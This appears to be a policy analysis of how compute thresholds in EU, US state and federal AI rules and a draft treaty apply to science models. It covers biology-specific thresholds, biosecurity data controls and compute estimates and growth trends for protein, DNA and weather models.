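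New York and Illinois use the same three conditions and the same threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended 2026 form, adds an exemption for Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and for accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. An exemption based on who trains the model is much easier to check than one based on the model's subject, because cloud companies already know who their customers are. But it is a poor substitute, because it would protect a university's language model and not a drug company's protein model.

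The Illinois wording comes from the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the enacted law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two states.

Federal proposals have mostly built on the states' definition of a frontier model. A draft of the Great American AI Act largely follows it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. The bill would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise its compute threshold by regulation, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If science models grew towards the threshold, the official could raise it to keep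 them out, but this would also exempt language models of the same size. Congress had passed neither proposal by early December 2026. By contrast, a 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models gave no compute figure and, as Crowell & Moring explain, left the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

### What the hardware can show

Most of these conditions turn on facts that a power meter or a chip counter does not record.

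| Condition | Where it applies | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ or 10²⁶ operations | EU; US states | Number of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation |
| Generates language, or images or video from text | EU | The model's outputs |
| Can perform a wide range of tasks | EU | Tests of the model |
| Broad data set | US states | The training data |
| Designed for generality | US states | The developer's plans and documents |
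| Adaptable to many tasks | US states | Tests after further training |
| Offered on the EU market | EU | The developer's commercial decisions |

Some of this evidence doesn't exist during training. A developer may not have decided whether to sell the model, and nobody can fully test the range of a half-trained model.

Hardware records alone may not give even the number of operations that the rules count. SB 53 adds the computation used for any later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. If the fine-tuning happened a year later on other chips, a meter would record two jobs with nothing to connect them. For the EU's systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission also counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data for training. That work is inference, so even a perfect training detector would not flag it.

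People who favour the exclusion can reply that the law can define which models it covers and use the hardware only to measure training compute. Similarly, an electricity meter records how much electricity a building uses, while the supplier knows from the contract whether the building is a house or a factory. The Commission already accepts estimates of training compute from the hardware formula, as long as the developer believes they are accurate to within 30%. An outsider who has to guess the utilisation may be much less accurate, as with GraphCast.

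This division of labour works well when the developer is known and cooperative. A weather centre can state what it is training, and a regulator can check this by inspecting records or testing the model's outputs. It works much less well for secret runs, which are a large part of the reason for wanting a detector. If a detector's report prompts an inquiry, a company hiding a language model can claim that it is training a protein model.

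The exclusion also removes paperwork that would help the regulator identify a flagged training run. In the EU, developers judge for themselves whether a model is general-purpose, and a weather centre that correctly decides its model isn't has nothing to file under these rules. If a detector flagged the centre's run, the regulator would have no earlier notice to match it with, and at first could not tell the centre from a company that had failed to report a chatbot.

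Regulators could deal with this by putting the burden of proof on the operator. The EU already does something similar for general-purpose models at 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, and can argue in the notification that the model does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter obligations apply. A hardware-based rule could likewise treat every flagged run above its threshold as general-purpose until the operator showed otherwise. The weather centre would have to identify itself and provide some evidence, but would then have no further obligations.

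With that change, the exclusion comes close to Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter. Under their proposal, however, reviewers could still require safety measures for a narrow but dangerous model, whereas under the exclusion they would have to exempt it once the operator had shown that it was narrow.

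## The case for stricter rules on some science models, chiefly in biology

A model that can do only one kind of thing may still be able to do great harm in biology. For example, a model that can't write a sentence might help someone make a virus more dangerous. The argument for exempting narrow models depends on their being unable to do such harm.

Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that specialised biology models pose a different danger from chatbots. The usual worry about chatbots is that they could bring novices up to the level of the thousands of people who can already make a virus without AI. A specialised biology model would be of little use to most novices, but it could help an expert make something worse than any known pathogen. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to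 put pandemics first because a transmissible pathogen can keep spreading, whereas the harm from a toxin is self-limiting.

On this view, a rule should consider a model's subject, as the exclusion does, but use it to impose stricter requirements on some science models rather than to exempt them. A large weather model could go unreported, while the developer of a much smaller genome model would have to report it.

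### The biological threshold in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations in general but at 10²³ for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Both thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own.

The duties were the same in both tiers. A company had to tell the government what training it planned, who held the finished model's parameters and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of safety tests, including any on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to obtain biological weapons. The section did not limit the training itself.

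The White House did not explain there why it made the second figure a thousand times lower, but the most likely reason is that biology models are small. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one model above 10²³, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, and over a dozen within a factor of ten of that figure. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed them all. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biology tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. That would explain a hundredfold gap, and the remaining factor of ten looks like extra caution. When the thresholds were set, the largest protein model already exceeded the biological one, though probably no language model had reached the general one.

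To apply the lower figure, a regulator would need to know how much compute a run used and whether its data was primarily biological. The chips can supply an estimate of the compute, but someone would have to examine the data and decide what "primarily" means, because section 4.2 doesn't say what unit to measure the data in. An amino acid is written as one letter and is usually one token, while a token of English text is about four letters long. If 60% of a model's training tokens were amino acids and the rest were English, biology would make up most of the data by tokens but only about 27% by letters.

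Hooker objected that developers could exploit the 50% line. Epoch AI shows that they could also fall on its lenient side without trying. Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text and some protein and DNA databases, used more than 10²³ operations but was probably exempt because most of its data was text. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations typically uses around ten trillion tokens of data. Its developer could include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences, about two trillion tokens at 300 amino acids each, and the data would still be four fifths text. The model might match or beat smaller models that a company would have to report.

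A lower threshold for biology also makes a detector's reports harder to use. Under an exemption for science, the regulator has to determine a run's subject only if the run exceeds the general threshold. If biology has a stricter threshold, any run between 10²³ and 10²⁶ might be covered. That range includes many language models, and their training looks much like a protein model's in chip-level measurements. The incentive to mislabel also reverses, since the developer of a protein model now gains by describing it as something else.

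These training runs can use relatively little hardware. MIRI's drafters calculate that 16 H100 chips, the most their treaty would leave unmonitored, could perform 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. The executive order's hardware provision would not have helped much to detect such runs, because it required reports on computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. The 768 A100 chips that trained xTrimoPGLM-100B had a combined peak of about one four-hundredth of that. A separate provision, on foreign customers of American cloud companies, used the 10²⁶ threshold and had no lower threshold for biological models.

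The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, as Pannu and colleagues note, developers had built genome models using more than 10²³ operations. Two federal policies adopted since then address biological risk but do not replace the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that a July 2026 policy on high-risk research does not prohibit purely computational work, including building models, unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a hostile country. A November 2026 policy on screening synthetic DNA orders places duties on DNA makers and their customers, but not necessarily on model developers.

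### What biology models add to the risk

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025) assessed what biology tools could contribute to three kinds of misuse.

| Task | What AI tools could do in March 2025 | What limited the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Design a toxin or other single molecule | Already able to | Harm would probably stay local |
| Make an existing pathogen more virulent | Might predict some specific features | Too little data; biological interactions are hard to model |
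| Design a new virus from scratch | No tool could | No known dataset for training such a tool |

The tools were therefore weakest where the potential harm was greatest. A design on a computer is also harmless until someone produces it, and the committee found that AI did not necessarily make production easier. These findings were 21 months old by December 2026, and those in the second and third rows are the most likely to have changed. Even at the time, Pannu and colleagues were somewhat less reassuring. They listed the abilities that would worry them most and judged that scientists had fully demonstrated one of them, the design of viral variants that escape immunity.

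Halstead's point that novices can't use these tools is weakening too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, reports that AI agents built on language models can already do some of the work of choosing and running biology tools. More people may now be able to use a small model that only a specialist could operate in 2024, even though the model itself has not changed.

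All of this rests on little evidence. The National Academies found "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of biology tools, and Pannu and colleagues knew of no published independent assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

One reason is that the tests can themselves be dangerous. Testers can check whether a chatbot will explain how to make a known pathogen by asking it for information that experts already have. But to check whether a biology model can design a worse virus than any in nature, they might have to produce the design and then make the virus to see whether the design works. Halstead therefore suggests that governments review the published literature for signs of dangerous abilities before asking for tests. The danger of testing is a problem for the argument that the lower threshold can serve as a first filter. The filter works for language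 models because a closer examination follows, but that examination is difficult in biology.

RAND, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience systematically rated 57 state-of-the-art biology tools on their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they should be assessed case by case. Even among these state-of-the-art tools, about half got neither rating. RAND is now building a public website to rate new tools as they appear.

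Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) reports that of more than 360 biology models on which Epoch AI collected information, fewer than 3%, or about ten, had any safeguard. Safeguards included leaving dangerous data out of training, evaluating the model's risks, having the finished model refuse some requests, and controlling who can use it. The share among all biology models is probably even lower, because Epoch AI gave priority to recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact, and the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

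It is easy to read too much into that figure. Halstead thinks most biology tools pose limited risks, and a model that predicts how an enzyme folds may not need to refuse any requests. The share of dangerous models with safeguards would be more informative, but Epoch AI did not publish it and releases its detailed safeguards data only on request, to protect sensitive information.

### Small models below the threshold

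People can accept that some biology models are dangerous and still think compute is the wrong way to find them. Heim and Koessler are unsure about a compute threshold for biology models for two reasons. Researchers have published little on whether these models reliably improve with more compute. The models are also cheap to train, so a threshold low enough to be useful might cover more developers than a regulator could handle.

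Some biology models are built for one task, while others, such as ESM3, learn from a large body of sequences and can serve many purposes. Data quality matters much more for the single-task tools than for a chatbot. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structure, learned from the structures of about 200,000 proteins. That dataset is tiny by the standards of language models, but experimenters took decades to assemble it. A compute threshold makes more sense for the broad sequence models. Epoch AI reports that protein language models have gained a lot from scale, and that xTrimoPGLM-100B beat a smaller model from Meta on most tests.

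Halstead counted three publicly known models above 10²³ FLOP, one of which, Galactica, was trained mostly on text. RAND's index puts 13 tools in its highest category, Red. The counts differ in date and in the kinds of tool they cover, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it would be surprising if most of the Red tools had used that much compute.

Lowering the threshold to 10²² operations would catch more of these models, but it would also bring in runs that cost only about $7,000 in chip rental. In 2024 the rule would have covered more than a dozen models, many from university groups working on ordinary problems such as drug design. The developers are also scattered across many countries, and Halstead expects that some would move to avoid regulation. Most of them publish their models for anyone to download, and users can cheaply remove safeguards from a downloaded model, so even a rule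 that covered these developers might achieve little.

A defender of the executive order can reply that reporting is a light burden, and that a threshold can be useful without catching every dangerous model. A government would probably want to know if someone built a biology model ten times larger than any before it. This argument seems right for broad sequence models, since new abilities may well appear first in the largest ones, but it is a weak argument for relying on compute to find dangerous single-task tools.

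### Controlling data instead of compute

Two developers have, in effect, tested how much a biology model's abilities depend on particular data. EvolutionaryScale left viral proteins out of the training data for a version of ESM3. The team behind Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans). In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report that ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses, and that Evo 2 did badly at predicting which changes to a human virus's genome would harm or help it. Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on human viruses. The model got better at predicting human viral sequences that were in neither round of training, and at recognising variants that escape immunity.

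These results complicate any rule based on compute. Epoch AI found that only 2% of the sequences in UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases, are viral. Leaving them out saves a developer about 2% of the compute, which is far less than the error in an outsider's estimate. A meter could therefore record almost the same total for two runs even if only one produced a model that was good at viruses. Adding the missing data later through fine-tuning also takes little compute. Heim and Koessler give around 1% of the main run as typical for fine-tuning, which would be about 10²¹ FLOP for a model trained with 10²³ FLOP.

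Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to control the most sensitive biological data before it reaches developers. Computing power and code are widely available, they argue, while biological data is expensive and takes expertise to produce. They propose five levels of control.

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority | Unrestricted |
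| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs of who used what |
| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals cross between species, persist or avoid detection | Only for people with accredited identities |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Advance screening |

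For the top two levels, researchers would work in a secure computing facility. They would send their code to the facility instead of downloading the data, and could not take away the parameters of a model trained on the most hazardous material. Such facilities exist for health records but have not hosted large AI training runs, which Bloomfield and colleagues expect would require special clusters or help from cloud companies. These facilities would suit a hardware-based regime well because the operator would know what data each job used, so a detector's report from one of them would need little investigation.

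The idea has a good deal of support. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) notes that, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent misuse of biological AI. The National Academies also treat data as the best early warning. Their committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government would check models for a certain ability when a certain kind of dataset appeared. If researchers established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, for example, officials would test whether models could predict virulence.

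Critics doubt that data controls would work or be worth imposing. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* would restrict only newly created data, so anyone could still fine-tune a downloaded model on the virus sequences already on the internet. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025) cites experts who question whether leaving out pathogen data would limit dangerous abilities much, since design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede part of this. Their higher levels are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do, yet some models already predict how well a virus will replicate or spread from sequences alone. They write that the levels will need revision if models can generalise that far.

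Restrictions also hinder defence against disease. The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. The National Academies heard from vaccine researchers who wanted to use AlphaFold 3 against mpox but were locked out for several weeks because its developers had planned to block work on certain viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That helps only if officials act quickly, and vaccine teams would prefer to have the data before an outbreak begins.

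For now, developers decide which data to leave out. Pannu told Axios for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some developers make their best guess. Another option is to restrict access to the finished tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 report from NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, that proposed tiers of access based on each tool's risk. Neither approach requires anyone to measure training compute or detect a training run, but they also wouldn't reveal a secret run on data that is already public. A detector might still help there if the run was large enough to stand out.

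### Weather and materials models

No prominent person or group seems to advocate a stricter tier for weather or materials models. The executive order singled out biology, and Heim and Koessler discuss no other field when they consider thresholds for specialised models.

A better weather forecast might help an army plan an attack, but it would help everyone else as well, and a forecasting model can't cause dangerous weather. The case for stricter rules is somewhat stronger for materials models because their subject borders on chemistry. SB 53 lists chemical weapons alongside biological ones, and Pannu and colleagues mention that researchers have already explored using computers to design more toxic molecules.

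A toxic compound doesn't reproduce, though. Someone has to manufacture and spread all of it, which is why the National Academies expected the harm from AI-designed toxins to stay local. Advocates of a chemistry tier would also have to show that chemistry models become more dangerous as their training compute grows. Evidence for such a link is thin even in biology, where people have looked harder.

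## How much compute science models use, and which thresholds they cross

Whether a rule covers science models matters in practice only if some of them reach its threshold. The largest with known training compute are DNA and protein models that took between 10²⁴ and 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A new run of that size would break the ban in MIRI's draft treaty, but it is less than a quarter of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk and about 2% of the threshold in the US state laws.

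The table ranks ten prominent models. Microsoft's Aurora, GraphCast, AERIS and FourCastNet 3 forecast the weather, EDEN and Evo 2 model DNA, and the rest model proteins. Totals calculated only from the chips used and the training time assume 30% utilisation.

| Model | Parameters | Working | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 1.3 billion | 32 A100s for about 2.5 weeks | 5 × 10²¹ |
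| GraphCast | 36.7 million | 32 TPU v4 chips for about 4 weeks | 6 × 10²¹ |
| AERIS, version used for published forecasts | 1.3 billion | 6 × parameters × 1.04 million grid points × 3 million samples | 2 × 10²² |
| ESM2-15B | 15 billion | 6 × parameters × nearly 1 trillion tokens | just under 9 × 10²² |
| FourCastNet 3 | 711 million | Mostly 1,024 H100s for 78 hours | 9 × 10²² |
| ESMC 6B | 6 billion | Developer's figure | 2.4 × 10²³ |
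| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 6 × parameters × 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²³ |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | Developer's figure | just over 10²⁴ |
| EDEN, largest version | 28 billion | Developer's figure | 1.95 × 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | 6 × parameters × about 9 trillion letters | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

### How firm the totals are

The biology figures are firmer because most of these models are transformers, so the parameter formula can be used to check them. For example, Basecamp Research announced in January 2026 that training the largest version of its EDEN model took 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,008 Nvidia Hopper chips. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* describes the EDEN family as having up to 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion letters of DNA for training. Six times the product of those two numbers is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The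 formula omits some of the computation transformers use to compare tokens, which may explain the gap. Basecamp calls EDEN comparable in scale to GPT-4-class models, which seems generous. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 25 times EDEN's figure.

Both formulas can be applied to xTrimoPGLM-100B, but they give different results. Epoch AI reports that researchers at Tsinghua University and the company BioMap trained the model on 768 A100s from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At peak speed, those chips could have done 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The parameter formula gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the chips ran at roughly 18% of peak. An inspector who knew only the chips and the dates, and assumed the usual 30%, would have estimated 10²⁴ FLOP, the level of MIRI's ban.

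The figures for weather models are less certain. GraphCast's chips could have performed at most 2 × 10²² FLOP during training, while a layer-by-layer count of operations gives about 10²¹. These estimates range from a tenth of MIRI's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP to twice that threshold.

Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, describe three stages of training for the Nvidia weather model of that name. An H100 has a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format that developers mostly use for training, which gives these upper limits:

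- 1,024 H100s for 78 hours: 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP
- 512 A100s for 15 hours: 9 × 10²¹ FLOP
- 256 H100s for 8 hours: 7 × 10²¹ FLOP

FourCastNet 3's estimated training total is 3 × 10²³ operations if the chips ran at peak speed and 9 × 10²² at 30% of peak, so the assumed speed determines whether it crosses the 10²³ threshold. The true figure could be lower than both, because the model relies on spherical convolutions, which chips designed around large matrix multiplications may handle less efficiently. An observer who guesses the number format wrongly can also be out by a factor of ten. The Intel chips behind AERIS can do 458 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats but only 45 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

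Materials models are the hardest to compare with the thresholds. Meta's UMA, which predicts the energies of atoms and the forces on them, has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them for any one structure. Like GraphCast, it also applies the same parameters to many links between points, so its training compute can't be calculated from its size. By the hardware formula, a materials group using 256 H100s at 30% utilisation would take about 15 days to reach 10²³ FLOP.

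### Supercomputer speed records

Two weather and climate projects at US national laboratories have reported computing speeds that are easy to mistake for evidence of enormous training runs. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) describes a weather model trained at 10.21 exaFLOPS, or about 10¹⁹ operations per second, on 10,080 nodes of Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, which is unrelated to Microsoft's model of the same name. *ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 exaFLOPS on 32,768 GPUs for a model that turns coarse climate projections into detailed maps.

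These figures are speeds, but compute thresholds are set in total operations. A machine that sustained 10¹⁹ operations per second would reach each threshold in the following time.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Time at 10¹⁹ operations per second |
|---|---|
| 10²² | 17 minutes |
| 10²³ | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁴ | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 11.6 days |
| 10²⁶ | 116 days |

At ORBIT-2's speed, a training run would reach MIRI's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six and a half days, so the national laboratories could break the ban with a fairly short job. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP, however, would occupy a whole machine, shared by many research groups, for almost four months.

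The AERIS record came from a test of how fast a 40-billion-parameter version could train. Hatanpää and colleagues made their published forecasts with a 1.3-billion-parameter version. They estimated that the large version, at 50 samples per second, would need about 15 hours to process the 3 million samples they use for a full run. That run would take 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The parameter formula can't usually be used on weather models, but it can be used on AERIS, a transformer that treats every point on its grid as a token. It gives 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP for the large version and the 2 × 10²² in the table for the 1.3-billion-parameter version.

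An intermediate version may turn out to use the most compute. Hatanpää and colleagues were pursuing runs with 13 billion parameters and expected them to need about a week on an exascale machine, or 1.5 million node-hours. At the speed they measured for that version, this would be about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Evo 2 used. It is also some 20 times what training on 3 million samples would require at that size, so they may have meant a much longer run or several runs. If a single run did use that much, the resulting model would be the only weather model here above the threshold of MIRI's ban.

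Parameter counts, like speeds, can mislead about how much compute a model used. Wang and colleagues mention ORBIT, an earlier forecasting model that Oak Ridge scaled to 113 billion parameters, more than xTrimoPGLM has. Fitting a model of that size onto a supercomputer doesn't mean that anyone trained it for long. ORBIT-2 set its record for input length, 4.2 billion tokens at once, with a version of only 9.5 million parameters.

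### Counting models against each threshold

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it applies | Models in the first table above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring | 8 (all except Aurora and GraphCast) |
| 10²³ | Executive Order 14110, for biology; EU, as one of its criteria | 5 (ESMC 6B, xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3, EDEN, Evo 2) |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: ban | 3 (ESM3, EDEN, Evo 2) |
| 10²⁵ | EU: presumption of systemic risk | 0 |
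| 10²⁶ | US state laws; Executive Order 14110, in general | 0 |

No science model on the list crosses the thresholds in transparency laws, but most cross those in a treaty meant to halt AI development. This is roughly as expected, since the legislators wanted to reach only a handful of frontier developers and the treaty's drafters wanted to set limits well below the frontier.

The count at 10²² FLOP is much too low because it covers only ten well-known models. By 2024 Epoch AI already knew of more than a dozen biology models within a factor of ten of 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knows exactly how many models are above 10²², partly because estimates differ. Epoch AI lists ProtBERT, a protein model from 2020, among those trained with at least 10²² FLOP, whereas *ProtModernBERT* (2026) puts it at 6 × 10²¹. The counts at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are more reliable because such training runs cost millions of dollars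 and researchers notice models of that size. A company could still have trained a large biology model without announcing it.

All five models above 10²³ FLOP are biological. The lower threshold in Executive Order 14110 would have covered each of them if its developer was under US jurisdiction, but the general threshold would have covered none. In the EU, the same five meet the compute criterion, so their status depends on what they generate and how many tasks they can do. The European Commission's example of a narrow weather model is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, about 11 times the estimate for FourCastNet 3. Judging by these figures, no weather model that large exists yet, although the Argonne team may be working towards one.

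Which thresholds a model crosses also depends on how its compute is estimated. If an inspector had only chip-hours and assumed peak speed to be safe, Aurora and GraphCast would move above 10²², FourCastNet 3 above 10²³ and xTrimoPGLM-100B above 10²⁴. This would change which science models a low threshold covers, but none of them would reach 10²⁵.

Large language models are far more common than science models at this scale. Kumar and Manning reported about 30 publicly available models of all kinds above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10²⁶. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one. Even if a few biology models had crossed either threshold by then, they would be a small share of a regulator's work.

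Many scientific models are trained with less than 10²² FLOP. *ProtModernBERT* gives figures of about 10²¹ FLOP for a small version of ESM2 with 150 million parameters and 1.6 × 10²¹ for AMPLIFY, a similar protein model. The 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored could do 10²¹ FLOP in under 18 hours at full speed. Most scientists don't train a model from scratch. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, estimate that about 20,700 scientific papers published in 2023 customised an existing foundation model, for instance by fine-tuning it. Nearly three quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters. Fine-tuning a model of that size normally takes a tiny fraction of 10²² FLOP, but it still counts as training, so without a compute threshold a regulator could receive thousands of flags a year for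 such runs.

### Growth since 2021

In early 2024 Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biology models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. At that rate, science models would soon have reached most thresholds. But in a later analysis with more models, Villalobos and Atanasov describe rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and a marked slowdown afterwards.

Epoch AI separated protein language models, such as ESM, from specialised models that predict one kind of property, such as AlphaFold. The largest protein language models use about ten times more compute than the largest specialised ones. For each kind, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the models that were among the four largest when they came out, and allowed the growth rate to change once. The change came in May 2021 for protein language models and in May 2022 for specialised ones. The figures below are yearly growth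 factors since those dates, with uncertainty intervals.

| Models included in the trend | Protein language models | Specialised protein models |
|---|---|---|
| Largest only | 4.0 (2.0–7.5) | 2.3 (1.3–4.4) |
| Four largest | 3.7 (2.0–6.0) | 2.2 (1.1–7.4) |
| Ten largest | 2.7 (0.7–8.3) | 4.3 (0.3–22) |

The figures usually quoted, 3.7 and 2.2 in the middle row, are based on 18 and 17 models and are sensitive to which models are included. In the bottom row, which uses the ten largest models, specialised models seem to grow faster than protein language models instead of more slowly, and the intervals don't rule out that both kinds are shrinking. The slowdown is also uncertain. A trend with a break fitted the protein language models better than steady growth did, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

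A rough projection can start from EDEN (January 2026), a DNA model trained with 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This assumes that training compute grows at the same rate for DNA models as for protein language models.

| Growth per year | First biology model above 10²⁵ | First above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 2028 | 2031 |
| 3.7 times | 2027 | 2029 |
| 6.0 times | Around the end of 2026 | 2028 |

The slower rows look more plausible, because the record has recently grown more slowly than any of them. It stood at 6 × 10²³ when xTrimoPGLM-100B finished training in June 2023. Evo 2 raised it to 2.2 × 10²⁴ in early 2025, and EDEN, almost a year later, used slightly less compute. The record therefore rose less than fourfold in two and a half years, or about 1.7 times a year. At that pace no biology model would reach 10²⁶ until about 2033. But the record depends on a few developers' decisions, and one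 well-funded company could break the trend with a single run.

The projection for specialised models is too uncertain to be of much use. If the largest now use about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth or less of the compute used by the top biological language models, growth of 2.2 times a year would take them to 10²⁶ in about nine years. It would take three and a half years at the top of Epoch's interval for the growth rate, and more than 70 at the bottom.

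Training compute has grown faster in at least one line of weather models. The first FourCastNet, in 2022, trained on 64 A100s for about 16 hours, which is roughly 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 30% utilisation. FourCastNet 3 used about 260 times as much three years later. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and much of the increase came from a change in method that other teams can make only once. But public funding may also increase the compute used. Argonne and Oak Ridge, which produced AERIS and ORBIT-2, belong to the US Department of Energy. The department's Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025, includes plans to train scientific foundation models on its supercomputers.

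Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used by frontier general-purpose models, so biology models growing by 3.7 times would slowly fall further behind. They would still eventually cross a fixed threshold, but not one that moved with the frontier. Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and expect it to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. Since two models had already passed 10²⁶ by April 2025, such a threshold would have been above 10²⁵ even then, higher than the compute of every science model in the first table.

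### Limits from data

More compute helps a model only while the model can still learn from its data, and several fields are running short of data.

Almost every global weather model is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It provides about 350,000 hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2022. Nobody can collect new observations of past weather, and each new year adds only 8,760 snapshots, or about 2.5%.

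In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) tested how far additional compute improves a weather model. They trained a plain transformer in many sizes on the ERA5 weather dataset, with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and found the best combination of model size and amount of training for each budget. The error fell predictably as the budget rose. To see whether this trend continued, they trained two larger models, one with 385 million parameters and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and one with 1.24 billion parameters and 2.25 × 10²¹ FLOP. In both, the error began to level off before reaching the predicted value. They suggest that the amount of data, and its resolution in space and time, may be the limit.

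That was well below 10²², but it doesn't rule out weather models large enough to concern a regulator, because the result comes from one design and one measure of error. The wider evidence is mixed. Subramanian and colleagues note that Aurora's developers found steady gains from larger models, though they also trained it on data beyond ordinary weather records, such as pollutants and sea conditions. Another group, working at a coarser resolution, found that performance stalled even in small models.

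Developers also have reasons to spend more compute on the same record. FourCastNet 3 produces an ensemble, a set of different forecasts from one starting point that shows how uncertain the weather is. In the main stage of training, it made 16 forecasts from each snapshot, which multiplied the work by about 16 without any new data. Based on the published number of steps, it also passed through the record about ten times. Hatanpää and colleagues used only six-hourly snapshots, so their 3 million samples amount to about 50 passes. Finer records would ease the limit on data itself, since halving the distance between grid points gives four times as many points.

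Protein databases contain many near-copies, so developers of protein models remove most of them, which leaves a fairly small training set. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, point out that Meta trained its ESM2 family for about 45 passes over some 20 billion amino acids, and that the 15-billion-parameter version was only marginally better than the 3-billion-parameter one. In their own tests on a similar set, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to fill in hidden amino acids began to memorise the data. One trained to predict the next amino acid didn't memorise the data in the same way, but gained less and less from the extra size.

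Cheng and colleagues added sequences from soil, seawater and other environmental samples, which brought the total to 194 billion distinct amino acids and removed the problem at that scale. They then trained more than 300 models to find how much data suits a given amount of compute. Their fitted formulas imply that a single pass through the larger set is best matched with only about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need three to nine passes, depending on the training method. These numbers are only indicative, because the formulas were fitted at 10²¹ FLOP and below, far short of 10²⁴. Ten times more compute lowers the loss by only 6 to 8%.

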